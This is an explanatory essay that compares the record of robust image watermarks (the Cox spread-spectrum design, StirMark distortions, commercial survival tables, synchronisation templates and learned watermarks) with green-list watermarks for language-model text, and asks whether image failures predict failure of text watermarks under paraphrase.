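# Does the failure of robust image watermarks predict the failure of text watermarks under paraphrase?

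## How image and text watermarks work, and what a prediction from one to the other would mean

A digital watermark is a statistical signal in an image, sound recording or text that people do not notice but a detector with the right key can find. The owner of a photograph, for example, could hide a watermark in it and later use it as evidence of ownership. Research on watermarks grew quickly in the 1990s, when publishers and film and music companies feared that perfect digital copies would make piracy easy. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, report 2 publications on digital watermarking for 1992 and 103 for 1998.

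Watermarks are now also used to show that a machine made something. The transparency duties of the European Union's AI Act apply from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). One of them requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Ball, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, 2026). The same duty therefore covers images and text, although the two media carry a mark in very different ways.

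Image watermarks have a longer record than text watermarks, and it is discouraging. Petitcolas and colleagues found that most image watermarks did not survive small random distortions, then wrote StirMark, a free program that warps a picture slightly enough that viewers hardly notice. Paraphrase looks like the natural counterpart for text, since it changes the words but keeps the meaning. Whether the image record is evidence about paraphrase depends on how the watermarks work and on the exact prediction.

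### Detection as a hypothesis test

A watermarking scheme consists of two programs, an embedder that adds a mark to content and a detector that decides whether a given piece of content has the mark. Both use the same key, a secret number that usually seeds a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of random-looking choices, so the detector can check the places where the embedder put the signal, while anyone without the key sees nothing odd.

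Patchwork, one of the simpler image watermarks that Petitcolas and colleagues describe, shows the principle. The embedder uses the key to choose many pairs of pixels, then makes one pixel in each pair slightly brighter and the other slightly darker. The detector regenerates the list of pairs from the key and adds up the differences in brightness within each pair. These differences roughly cancel out in an unmarked picture, because the picture is unrelated to the key, but in a marked picture they add up to more than chance would produce.

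The detector uses a statistical test. Its null hypothesis is that whoever made the content knew nothing of the key. It measures how far the score lies above what would be expected under that hypothesis, and reports a watermark when the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that pass the threshold anyway. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example for text. Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary at every position, and 65 of the 100 words in a passage are favoured. Chance alone would produce a count that high on the order of once in a thousand passages, so flagging the passage means accepting a false positive rate of about that size. A stricter threshold flags fewer human writers by mistake but misses more marked texts.

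For this reason, a detection rate means little without its false positive rate. Researchers often report the true positive rate at 1% false positives, the share of marked texts the detector catches when its threshold wrongly flags 1 in 100 unmarked ones. They also commonly report the AUC, the chance that a random marked item scores above a random unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

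*SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content in several media, defines the false positive rate for any fixed piece of content, where only the choice of key is random. A guarantee on that rate therefore holds for any kind of text. Software that guesses from style whether a machine wrote something cannot offer this guarantee, because its error rate depends on the writer.

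### Pixels, frequencies and what JPEG discards

A watermark's carrier is the part of the content that holds the signal. In an image, the obvious carrier is the grid of pixels, whose numbers give the brightness at each point, often on a scale from 0 to 255. Nobody can see a difference of 1 on that scale, so many early schemes hid data in the last binary digit of these numbers. Even mild filtering scrambles those digits.

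Ordinary JPEG compression can also erase a faint signal. A JPEG program divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts the 64 brightness values in each block into 64 frequency coefficients. Each coefficient gives the amount of one pattern in the block, from average brightness through slow changes between light and dark to the finest texture. This conversion loses almost nothing. The program then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, usually with larger steps for patterns that the eye hardly registers. With a step of 10, coefficients of 3 and 4 both become 0, so rounding erases a watermark that had raised a coefficient from 3 to 4.

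Designers concluded that a watermark should be placed where compression cannot remove it without spoiling the picture. Petitcolas and colleagues define a robust mark as one that nobody can feasibly remove or make useless without destroying the marked object, which usually means embedding it in the components that matter most to the viewer. The best-known design of the decade, by Ingemar Cox and colleagues, uses a spread-spectrum watermark, which spreads many tiny changes across those components for the detector to add up by correlation.

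Each pair of pixels is identified by its position in the picture, so the detector has to look in the same positions where the embedder wrote. If somebody shifts the picture by a few pixels, the signal is still in the file, but the detector adds up the wrong numbers. This loss of alignment between the key and the signal is called desynchronisation. A geometric attack causes it by shifting, rotating, stretching or bending the image so slightly that it looks the same.

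### Tokens and the green list

Sean Goedecke argues in the blog post *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026) that images contain noise the eye cannot see, whereas text is "a very compressed medium" in which readers notice almost any change, except the use of look-alike characters. A signal in the wording must therefore lie in the choice between acceptable wordings, and a language model makes such choices at every step.

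The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary that typically holds 50,000 or more. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, called the next-token distribution, and the software draws one token from it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) adds a step before each draw. A hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number, produces a seed from the preceding token. A random number generator uses the seed to split the vocabulary into a new green list and red list. The software then raises the scores of all green tokens by a fixed amount before drawing. If the green list that follows the word "a" contains "compromise" but not "decision", the model will write "The committee reached a compromise" somewhat more often than it otherwise would.

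A detector can find this token-level watermark without the model or the prompt. It uses the key and the text to rebuild the green list at each position, then counts the green tokens and compares the count with what unmarked text would be expected to contain. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, so a 36-token passage should contain about 9 green tokens by chance. The marked passage contained 28, and the probability of this happening by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion. They report the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected value. A threshold of 4 gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

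The method works only where several next tokens are plausible. After "Barack" the next token is almost certainly "Obama", whatever its colour. A rule that banned red tokens outright would sometimes block the name, while the milder rule allows it but gains almost no signal there. Similarly, a recited sentence such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has hardly any room for a watermark. Zhao and colleagues note that nearly all images, by contrast, contain so much randomness that designers assume there is enough. Repeated word pairs can also push unwatermarked text over the detection threshold, because a pair gets the same colour each time it appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair only once.

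In a follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) also compute the list from several preceding tokens, the number of which is called the context width, h. A larger h makes it harder for outsiders to work out the lists by observing which words follow which, but it also makes the watermark easier to damage, because changing one word changes the lists at several later positions.

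### Marking finished content and marking during generation

Patchwork alters an existing picture. Petitcolas and colleagues describe image marking in general this way, as a process that takes an image, a mark and a key and returns a marked image. Most image marks that researchers studied in the 1990s fit this description. The green-list rule instead acts while the model is writing the text, as do most watermarks for language models, including SynthID, which Google uses in its Gemini models.

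Both images and text can be watermarked either during generation or afterward. Before language models, researchers marked finished documents by moving lines of print up or down by a three-hundredth of an inch, or by swapping synonyms. Fernandez and colleagues watermark existing text by having a language model rephrase it with a generation-time watermark switched on. For images, some recent schemes plant a pattern in the random noise that the generator turns into a picture.

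Comparing the image marks of the 1990s with the text marks of the 2020s therefore means varying both the medium and the moment of marking. The moment matters partly because marking a finished photograph leaves an unmarked original, which some detectors, including the one Cox and colleagues designed, need for comparison. A text marked during generation never had an unmarked original, so its detector has to work without one.

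### Three claims inside one prediction

In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, Gleichauf and Geer (2024) argue from precedent. People have found cheap ways around earlier watermarks, for instance once good photocopiers appeared, and Gleichauf and Geer expect text watermarks to do even worse. Goedecke makes the same forecast for nearly the opposite reason, that text lacks the hidden noise that makes images easy to mark. The two forecasts therefore differ on whether images are a guide to text. "Image failure predicts text failure" can mean any of three things, and a finding that supports one may have no bearing on the others.

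The outcome claim is that people will also be able to remove text marks with little damage to the text. Testing it requires limits on the changes allowed because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a mark can be robust only relative to a class of changes, and no useful mark survives replacing the whole text with another. The fair comparison is a paraphrase attack, in which a person or a machine without the key rewords the text but keeps its meaning, just as StirMark alters a picture but keeps its look. If the true positive rate at 1% false positives then drops to around 1%, the detector flags marked texts about as often as unmarked ones, and the claim holds for that scheme. A rate that stays high on texts of ordinary length would count against the claim.

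In many cases, paraphrasing may weaken a mark without removing it. The follow-up by Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposes measuring how much text a detector needs, which suits these cases better than a pass-or-fail verdict. A mark that takes a thousand words to confirm is useless on a product review but may be good enough for a long report. Petitcolas and colleagues drew a general lesson from StirMark, that for any given image scheme one can invent a distortion that defeats it, though they left open whether an exception exists. A text scheme that withstood every meaning-preserving paraphrase would refute that general lesson for text, while breaking a single text scheme would only weakly support it.

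The mechanism claim is that text marks will fail for the same reason as image marks. For images, the suspected reason is desynchronisation, because spread-spectrum signals, as Petitcolas and colleagues explain, withstand noise well but timing errors badly. A paraphrase can damage a text mark in two ways. Suppose the green list depends on one preceding word, and "compromise" is green after "a" in the earlier example, "The committee reached a compromise". Rewording it as "The committee reached one compromise" keeps the word, but the detector now checks it against the list for "one", which resembles desynchronisation. Rewording it as "The members met halfway" removes the word, so there is nothing left to align. "The panel settled on a compromise" keeps the pair "a compromise", which still counts as green.

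A detector that recovers the mark from paraphrased text after restoring the alignment would support the mechanism claim. The claim fails if the remaining signal depends only on the share of word sequences that the paraphraser reused, and no realignment recovers the rest. The answer matters to designers because repairs devised for image watermarks will not carry over if text watermarks fail for a different reason, even if the outcome claim is true.

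The method claim is that the kind of test that exposed weaknesses in image watermarks will also expose weaknesses in text watermarks. Petitcolas and colleagues complained that robustness criteria and sample pictures varied from one system to the next, and they wanted a common benchmark. For text, the equivalent would be a fixed set of paraphrasers, used on every scheme and chosen without regard to how any scheme works. The claim gains support if testing with this set reveals weaknesses that the designers' own tests missed, and if the schemes rank in the same order when other people repeat the test on other texts. Both could happen even if some text watermarks pass, so the method claim does not depend on the outcome claim.

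Two findings would count against it. Schemes might pass the standard set but fail against an attack built specifically for them. Or the scores might depend mostly on who judges whether a paraphrase has kept the meaning, a difficulty that StirMark largely avoids because its distortions are so small. It is also somewhat uncertain which image test is the right model. Zhao and colleagues put paraphrasing in the same class as regeneration attacks, their term for having a generative model redraw a picture. On that view, a paraphrase is more like a redrawn image than like StirMark's slight bending of the picture.

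## Experiments on image watermarks, 1995 to 2001: the Cox design and StirMark

StirMark's results are strong evidence about image watermarks only if the watermarks it defeated were good, and at least one of them was. Ingemar Cox, Joe Kilian, Tom Leighton and Talal Shamoon presented that watermark at the first international workshop on information hiding in 1996, and the first patent application on it dates from September 1995. Their detector could still find the mark after compression that visibly degraded the picture, and after the picture had been printed, photocopied and scanned. But it failed on a picture that StirMark had altered by amounts that viewers hardly noticed.

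### Hiding the mark where it matters

Many earlier designers hid their marks in parts of the picture that the eye ignores, where compression or a simple blur can remove them with little visible damage. In their patent, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data* (2001), Cox and colleagues therefore put the mark in the perceptually significant components, whose loss a viewer would notice. An attack strong enough to remove the mark should then ruin the picture.

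The rule has a drawback, since viewers are also most likely to notice changes in these components. Cox and colleagues borrowed a solution from military radio, where engineers had used spread-spectrum transmission since the mid-1950s to resist jamming and avoid interception. The sender spreads a signal over so many frequencies that it is too weak to notice at any one of them, but a receiver who knows the pattern can add up the fragments. In their design, the frequencies of a picture serve as the radio band and the watermark as the signal.

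To mark a picture, the embedder first computes its discrete cosine transform (DCT), the same conversion that JPEG performs on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Here it takes the whole picture at once, so each coefficient gives the amount of one pattern that runs across the entire image. The embedder picks the 1,000 largest coefficients, leaving out the one for average brightness. In most pictures these belong to the slower changes between light and dark. It then draws 1,000 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and these numbers are the watermark. Each coefficient x, combined with its random number w, gives a new coefficient

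x′ = x(1 + αw)

where α sets the strength and is 0.1 by default. Finally, the embedder converts the coefficients back into pixels.

A coefficient of 200 becomes 210 when its random number is 0.5. About two thirds of the chosen coefficients change by less than 10%, and nearly all by less than 30%. Cox and colleagues made the change proportional to the coefficient because they assumed that a large coefficient can change more before anyone notices.

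Spreading the mark over more coefficients allows each change to be smaller. If an attacker adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every coefficient and the detector sums n contributions, the mark's part of the sum grows in proportion to n. The noise grows only in proportion to √n, because random errors partly cancel. The required strength α of the mark is therefore proportional to σ/√n, so four times as many coefficients allow changes half as large. An attacker who does not know the random numbers has to add strong noise to all the coefficients, which spoils the picture.

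This argument is sound for noise, but Cox and colleagues extended it to everything an attacker might do, writing in the patent, "Attacks and intentional signal distortions are thus treated as noise". Unlike this kind of noise, rotating a picture by half a degree moves the content without making it less clear, so the calculation above does not cover it.

### A similarity score in standard deviations

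The detector needs the unmarked original. It computes the coefficients of the original and of the suspect picture, then reverses the embedding formula at each of the 1,000 positions. This gives a recovered number w* = (x*/x − 1)/α, where x* is the coefficient in the suspect picture. If the coefficient in the example is still 210, the detector recovers 0.5. If compression has lowered it to 207, the detector recovers 0.35. The recovered list W* will hardly ever match the watermark W exactly, so the detector computes how similar they are:

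sim(W, W*) = (W · W*) / √(W* · W*)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

If a picture was made without knowledge of the watermark, the entries of W are random draws independent of the numbers W* that the detector extracts from it. The numerator of the score is then normally distributed with mean 0 and variance W* · W*, and dividing by the square root of that variance gives a standard normal variable. The score therefore counts standard deviations above chance, as the z-score does for text with a green list. Cox and colleagues call a chance score above 5 very unlikely, and under the normal distribution its probability is about 1 in 3.5 million. An owner with many watermarks on file needs a somewhat higher threshold, because each comparison is another opportunity for a false match. A perfectly preserved mark scores about 32, the square root of 1,000.

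The calculation requires only that W* be independent of W, so the detector can adjust the recovered numbers before comparing them, for example by subtracting their average, ignoring extreme values or keeping only their signs. Subtracting the average raised the scores of damaged pictures mainly by shrinking the denominator.

### What the mark survived

Cox and colleagues first ran the detector on a marked picture with 100 random watermarks, only one of which was correct, and only that one produced a strong response. They then damaged the picture. JPEG compression at 10% quality caused visible distortions, but even at 5% the detector's score stayed well above chance. The score also stayed well above chance after they shrank the picture to half its width and height, which discards three quarters of the data, and enlarged it again. When they kept only the central quarter of the picture, the detector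 still found the mark. They also averaged five copies of the picture, each with a different watermark, as five dishonest buyers might do, and the detector found all five watermarks.

In the test closest to ordinary piracy, Cox and his colleagues printed the picture, photocopied the print and scanned the copy. The scan had obvious patterns of fine noise. The watermark score rose well above chance after the detector subtracted the average of the recovered numbers and kept only their signs.

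Whenever a test changed the size or extent of the picture, however, Cox and colleagues undid the change before running the detector. They enlarged the half-size picture back to full size, filled in the area around the cropped quarter with pieces of the unmarked original, and rescaled the scan to 256 by 256 pixels. The tests are therefore good evidence that the mark withstands a large loss of data, but little evidence that it withstands uncorrected displacement.

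This assumption is explicit in the patent. To correct a rotated or stretched copy, a person finds at least four or nine matching points in the copy and the original by hand, and software uses them to reverse the distortion. This procedure, called registration, works for affine transformations, which move all parts of the picture according to a single rule, such as a rotation, a shift or a uniform stretch. Cox and colleagues list immunity to rotation, shifting, cropping and scaling among the properties of an effective watermark, but their own design has that immunity only if someone with the original aligns the two images.

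The patent also excludes ASCII text, the kind that language models write, in which the file stores each character as a number. Cox and colleagues wanted one method for sound, pictures and video, and they counted a scanned page of text as a picture. They give no reason for excluding ASCII text, but the embedding formula suggests one. A coefficient of 200 can become 201 without anyone noticing, whereas adding 1 to the code for the letter "a" turns it into "b". The Cox experiments therefore never tested a mark in wording, and any prediction about text based on them has to rest on something more general than this design.

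### From jitter to StirMark

In *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (1998), Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn began with audio watermarks, some of which altered the last binary digits of samples at positions chosen by a key. They cut a recording marked this way into chunks of 500 samples and deleted or duplicated one random sample in each, a method they called the jitter attack. After filtering, the change was barely audible, even in classical music, but the detector could no longer locate the marked digits. A more refined version could add or remove up to one sample in 50 of a voice recording without any perceptible effect.

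Suppose a mark consists of eight changes, +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1 and +1. A detector that multiplies each change by the corresponding value in the original mark and adds up the products gets 8. If noise reverses one of the changes, the sum is still 6. But if all eight changes shift by one place, with the last moving to the front, the sum is 0. A shift of one place is therefore enough to make the detector miss the mark, even though every change is still in the file at full strength.

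Pictures were vulnerable in the same way. Petitcolas and colleagues took a picture marked with the watermarking program SysCoP, then deleted some columns of pixels and duplicated others to keep the width the same. SysCoP had read the label without error before the change, but found no valid watermark afterwards.

StirMark applies the idea more systematically. Kuhn (1997) describes it as imitating what happens when someone prints a picture on a high-quality printer and scans it again. The program moves the corners of the picture by small random amounts, which shifts, turns, slants or stretches the content slightly. By default, a corner can move inward by at most 2% of the shorter side, or about 5 pixels in a picture 256 pixels wide. The program then calculates new pixel values from the old ones and changes each colour value by at most 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. One pass is practically invisible,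 but several in a row soon degrade the picture noticeably.

Kuhn meant StirMark as a minimum standard for image watermarks in general, and considered a mark that did not survive it "unacceptably easy to break". The marks did worse than expected in the first trials. For every watermarking tool Kuhn could find, StirMark could make the marks unrecognisable "more or less reliably", especially when medium-quality JPEG compression followed.

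A later version also bends the picture, most at the centre and almost not at all at the borders, and adds a fine, partly random ripple. Neighbouring parts of the picture therefore move by slightly different amounts, and no single rotation or stretch can put them all back. Finally, this version applies medium JPEG compression to make the distortions as effective as possible.

### The Cox mark after StirMark

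Petitcolas and colleagues tested the Cox design on a photograph of King's College Chapel in Cambridge, which they watermarked using the default settings of 1,000 coefficients and α = 0.1. StirMark reduced the similarity score from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the threshold for reporting a watermark.

A score of 3.74 counted as a failure by the standard of the time, but it is still evidence that the mark survived. If the score follows the normal distribution, an unmarked picture reaches 3.74 by chance only about once in 11,000 tries. Image researchers set strict thresholds because they wanted evidence of ownership. Researchers on text watermarks often accept 1% false positives, which corresponds to a threshold of about 2.3 on this scale, and the detector would have found the mark in the distorted photograph at that threshold. Comparing the two records without allowing for this difference makes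 image marks look weaker than they were.

The result also comes from one photograph. Kuhn recommended repeating every measurement with different random seeds, for example 100, to estimate how often StirMark defeats a scheme. Petitcolas and colleagues give only one pair of scores for the Cox mark, so their paper doesn't show whether 3.74 was typical.

Their account of the test also mentions no registration, although the designers had assumed it for pictures that had changed shape. The Cox mark had survived a real printer, photocopier and scanner, whereas StirMark only simulates a printer and a scanner. The missing registration is a likely reason for the different outcomes, but it may not be the only one, because the two tests also used different pictures and different versions of the detector's clean-up steps. Even with registration, the design would not have suited every purpose. For example,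 matching points by hand would be too slow for a program that searches the web for stolen pictures.

### Survival rates for commercial products

To compare watermarking schemes on equal terms, Petitcolas and Anderson (1998), in *Weaknesses of copyright marking systems*, tested six programs with the same 42 changes to the same five pictures. They marked each picture as strongly as they could without causing obvious and annoying distortions. *Evaluation of copyright marking systems* (Petitcolas and Anderson, 1999) reports the results for five of the programs as percentages. The table gives the share of altered pictures in which each mark survived.

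| Change to the picture | Digimarc | SureSign | EikonaMark | Giovanni | SysCoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring and similar filters | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| JPEG, ten quality levels from 90 to 5 | 56 | 72 | 90 | 12 | 58 |
| Scaling | 70 | 100 | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| Cropping | 100 | 100 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Rotation by up to 2 degrees | 82 | 58 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Slight random shift, turn or stretch (StirMark 1.0) | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
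| With uneven bending added (StirMark 2.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the six programs, including JK_PGS, produced a mark that survived StirMark 2.2 in any picture. With only five pictures per program, the test could easily have missed an occasional survival, but 30 failures in 30 attempts leave little doubt about the general result.

Most of the marks withstood compression much better than geometric changes. The JPEG survival rates understate how well the marks did in practice, because the tests included quality levels so low that the pictures had hardly any commercial value. The difference was clearest for EikonaMark, whose mark survived in 45 of 50 compressed pictures, more than any other program's, but in none of the pictures that had changed in size, extent or orientation. Its designers had evidently dealt with noise but not with changes in position.

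In the table, the Digimarc and SureSign watermarks survived in most of the cropped and rescaled pictures and after most of the small rotations, so small geometric changes did not always defeat image watermarks. Both also survived StirMark 1.0 in four pictures out of five, which is hard to reconcile with Kuhn's early report that the program defeated every available tool. The JPEG compression that Kuhn recommended as a second step may partly explain the difference. Both products' performance collapsed under StirMark 2.2, which added the uneven bending. But version 2.2 also compressed the picture, and Petitcolas and Anderson did not report the two effects separately.

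In their next round of tests, Petitcolas and Anderson replaced judgment by eye with a fixed limit on how much the watermark could change the picture. They embedded each mark as strongly as possible while keeping the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of the average pixel error, above 38 decibels. That limit corresponds to a typical error of about 3 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The measure ignores how the eye works, which probably put the tested programs at a disadvantage. They ran SureSign at its default strength because it could not be adjusted. They treated each program as a black box, applied the standard list of changes, and counted a mark as surviving only if the program recovered the entire hidden message without error.

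They tested a program from the University of Geneva and newer versions of Digimarc and SureSign. These are some of the survival rates, in per cent.

| Change to the picture | Digimarc | Geneva | SureSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 65 | 52 | 87 |
| Scaling | 81 | 81 | 97 |
| Scaling, then light JPEG | 72 | 81 | 83 |
| Cropping | 100 | 81 | 94 |
| Cropping, then light JPEG | 98 | 72 | 91 |
| Rotation, trimmed at the edges | 95 | 74 | 37 |
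| Horizontal shearing (slanting the picture) | 50 | 13 | 42 |
| Random geometric distortion | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Adding light compression to scaling or cropping lowered the survival rate by at most 14 percentage points, and in one case not at all, so compression of this strength cannot explain a fall to 17% or zero. The kind of geometric change mattered far more. Digimarc survived 95% of the rotations, which went up to 90 degrees, but only 17% of the random distortions, even though the randomly distorted pictures looked much less changed than the rotated ones.

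Petitcolas and Anderson mention a technique that could produce this pattern. Some programs embed an extra signal, called a synchronisation template, which helps the detector identify a particular transformation and reverse it before searching for the mark. This works for a rotation, because one angle describes the change to the whole picture. Random bending moves each region differently, so there is no single transformation to reverse.

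StirMark 2.2 defeated all the products in the first table, and its random distortions defeated nearly all the marks in the second. Ordinary rotation, scaling and cropping defeated some products completely and others only occasionally. The common belief that StirMark erased nearly every robust image watermark therefore needs some qualification. "Erased" is also too strong because the 1999 rules counted a mark as lost if its message had one wrong digit, whereas most tests of text watermarks check only whether a mark is present. Neither table includes false positive rates, so these results can't be converted into the true positive rates that text researchers report.

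### Noise, timing and what remained unproven

Petitcolas and colleagues attribute this pattern to desynchronisation. Spread-spectrum signals tolerate noise but not timing errors, and simple watermark detectors have no good way to resynchronise.

This affects the Cox detector in a second way, because the detector also relies on the original picture. In the earlier example, a coefficient went from 200 to 210. If a shift of a few pixels then changes it to 150, the detector compares 150 with the original 200 and recovers −2.5 instead of 0.5. A shift can change a coefficient this much without visible damage, because the coefficient depends on exactly where the light and dark areas lie. Normally the comparison cancels out the picture and leaves only the mark, but after a shift it also leaves the difference between the picture's old and new coefficients, which can easily be several times larger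 than the mark.

Echo hiding, an audio scheme, offers some independent support for the diagnosis. It adds echoes too short for listeners to perceive, with one delay standing for 0 and another for 1. Its detector measures the delay between a sound and its echo, and deleting an occasional sample barely changes that delay because both move by nearly the same amount. Echo hiding was one of the few audio marks to survive the jitter attack, as we would expect if the others failed because they lost alignment.

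Petitcolas and colleagues tried several ways of removing the echoes that echo hiding adds. Their first attempts failed, but they eventually succeeded with a method that estimates each echo and subtracts it, repeating until none is left. Echo hiding had passed the general test but failed against an attack designed for it alone. That kind of failure would count against the method claim for text.

The diagnosis also made Petitcolas and Anderson fairly hopeful. They thought the main difficulty was recognising marks after distortion, more than embedding them, so better detectors might help as much as better marks. This makes sense only if the signal is still in the picture. StirMark gives reason to think it is, since it moves the content by a few pixels and changes the colours very little, and the remaining score of 3.74 also suggests this. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn did not report the direct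 test, which would have been to realign a distorted picture, run the same detector again and see whether the score returned to near 21.

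## Later experiments on images: restored alignment, learned watermarks and regeneration

Dugelay and Petitcolas's *Possible counter-attacks against random geometric distortions* describes an experiment in which Davoine and colleagues realigned a distorted picture using an undistorted version. They divided the undistorted version into triangular patches, found the matching patches in the distorted copy, worked out how each had moved and reversed the movements. The detector could then read the watermark correctly in many cases. The method worked less well when the local distortion was large or was combined with a change to the whole picture, because the software then matched the wrong patches.

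Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues (2001), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks*, distinguish removal attacks from geometric attacks. No amount of processing can recover the mark after a removal attack. A detector could still read the mark after a geometric attack if it regained perfect alignment, although the search might take too long to be practical. Designers could therefore hope to repair the failure of the 1990s, and they largely did so over the next 25 years.

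### Templates and invariant features

The method of Davoine and colleagues has limited use because it needs an undistorted version of the picture, marked or unmarked, for comparison. Without one, a detector has to search over at least four unknowns: the horizontal shift, the vertical shift, the rotation angle and the scale. To avoid this search, O'Ruanaidh and Pereira (1998), in *A Secure Robust Digital Image Watermark*, looked for features of a picture that shifting, rotation and scaling do not change.

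They started from the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). Shifting the picture changes only the phases, so a mark in the magnitudes survives. Rotating the picture rotates the pattern of magnitudes by the same angle, and enlarging the picture shrinks the pattern. Redrawing this pattern with the angle on one axis and the logarithm of the distance from the centre on the other turns a rotation into a shift along the first axis and a change of size into a shift along the second. In a second Fourier transform, these shifts also change only the phases, so the magnitudes, called Fourier-Mellin features, are the same for a picture and for a shifted, rotated or resized copy.

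This proved difficult to implement, so O'Ruanaidh and Pereira settled for a synchronisation template, a set of random points placed in the magnitudes according to a key. The detector finds the offset at which the redrawn magnitudes best match the template. That offset gives the angle and the scale, which the detector corrects for before looking for the watermark. O'Ruanaidh and Pereira expected the template to be more robust than the watermark because it carries less information. Specifying the angle and the scale to one part in a thousand takes about 20 bits, whereas a typical watermark held about 100.

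When the original image is not available, the picture itself interferes with a mark at low frequencies, where Cox and colleagues had put theirs. O'Ruanaidh and Pereira therefore used middle frequencies, which compression preserves less well.

By 2001 Voloshynovskiy and colleagues considered rotation, scaling and similar changes "more or less a solved issue". Random bending still defeated most commercial tools, though they knew of some recent methods that resisted it. Dugelay and Petitcolas point out that six numbers can describe any affine change, but no fixed number is enough for bending, because one can always add finer ripples. Hartung and colleagues proposed working in small blocks. Bending has to move the pixels within a 10 by 10 block almost uniformly, or the distortion would be visible, so the detector can search for the best alignment block by block. Dugelay and Petitcolas also show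 one photograph from which a detector recovered a 32-bit message, without the original, after StirMark 3.1, a mirror flip and a rotation by 3 degrees.

Templates also gave attackers a new target. The template points appear as peaks in the magnitudes, so an attacker can find and erase them without the key. Even a small rotation then prevents the detector from aligning the mark. In 1998 Pereira thought noise was very unlikely to disable the template before it spoiled the picture. In 2001 Pereira co-wrote the article that described the more selective attack of erasing the peaks.

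That article also reports that the best schemes by then did well against StirMark, whose distortions do not use what an attacker might know about the watermark. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues proposed a second-generation benchmark with attacks that use such knowledge. In several of them, software treats the watermark as noise and estimates it from the marked picture, then subtracts the estimate or copies it onto another picture to cause a false alarm. Others combine noise removal with random bending, or template removal with a small rotation. Their analysis partly supported the Cox design, since a mark is hardest to estimate when its strength follows the picture's spectrum. StirMark had exposed a real weakness, but within about four years a good score on it was no longer good evidence that a mark was secure, which is less encouraging for the method claim.

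### Networks trained on damaged pictures

Most newer designs use machine learning to find a robust pattern, so nobody has to design a template. One neural network, the embedder, writes a message into the picture as a faint pattern, and another, the extractor, reads it back. During training, software randomly alters each marked picture before the extractor reads it, for example by cropping, rotating, brightening or compressing it. When the extractor misreads the message, the software adjusts both networks to make that error less likely. After training, the extractor can still read the message in pictures that have undergone the kinds of changes used in training.

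JPEG compression makes it harder to train the networks. Training requires calculating how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the error, but JPEG rounds its numbers, so a tiny change usually has no effect. In *Pixel Seal*, Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) get around this by compressing the picture normally but calculating the adjustment as if compression had changed nothing.

The embedder must also keep the mark invisible, so another network, the discriminator, learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, while the embedder learns to make them indistinguishable. This conflicts with keeping the mark readable, because the embedder could hide the mark best by adding none. Souček and colleagues at Meta therefore start training with a visible mark and fade it later. When they used the final, faint strength from the start, the networks learned nothing, and the extractor got half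 the bits right, as it would by guessing.

They tested their system, Pixel Seal, and several others on 1,000 AI-generated pictures. MBRS, an older system designed mainly for JPEG, recovered nearly all its bits after compression but only 52% after geometric changes such as cropping. EikonaMark had shown the same weakness in 1999. Pixel Seal recovered 98% of its 256-bit message after compression, 95% after geometric changes, and 91% after cropping, compression and a brightness change combined. If the bits read from an unmarked picture were as random as coin tosses, 91% of them would match the message by chance in about one picture in 10⁴⁴.

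Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, warn that the bits usually do not behave like coin tosses, which makes such calculations unreliable. They instead set the threshold by running the detector on unmarked pictures. Google's SynthID-Image has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector found the mark in 99.98% of the altered photographs, and the rate was the same for spatial changes alone. When they combined several alterations at their harshest settings, it found 98%. The detection rates of seven rival systems after spatial changes ranged from 25% to 84%. One of them, StegaStamp, detected 100% of marks after added noise but only about 25% after spatial changes.

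Google chose the alterations for both the training and the test, which probably favours SynthID-O over its rivals. Both companies concentrated on what ordinary users do to pictures, so the figures are better evidence about everyday handling than about deliberate distortion. Even so, rotation and cropping completely defeated several products of the 1990s and now hardly affect the best systems, so the early failures did not mean that image marks could never withstand geometric changes.

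### Redrawing the picture

Generative models can damage a watermark without shifting any part of the picture. A diffusion model, which normally turns random noise into a picture, can also add some noise to a finished picture and then remove it. The result looks much like the original, but the model has replaced the fine detail with newly generated detail. An autoencoder, which reduces a picture to a compact description and rebuilds it from that, has a similar effect.

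An, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *WAVES*, compared this kind of regeneration with ordinary distortions in a benchmark of 26 attacks. They tested three watermarks that sit in different places:

- StegaStamp uses a neural network to add its mark to a finished picture.
- Stable Signature builds the mark into the decoder, the last stage of an image generator, which produces the pixels.
- Tree-Ring plants a pattern in the random noise from which the generator starts, and its detector runs the process backwards to recover that noise.

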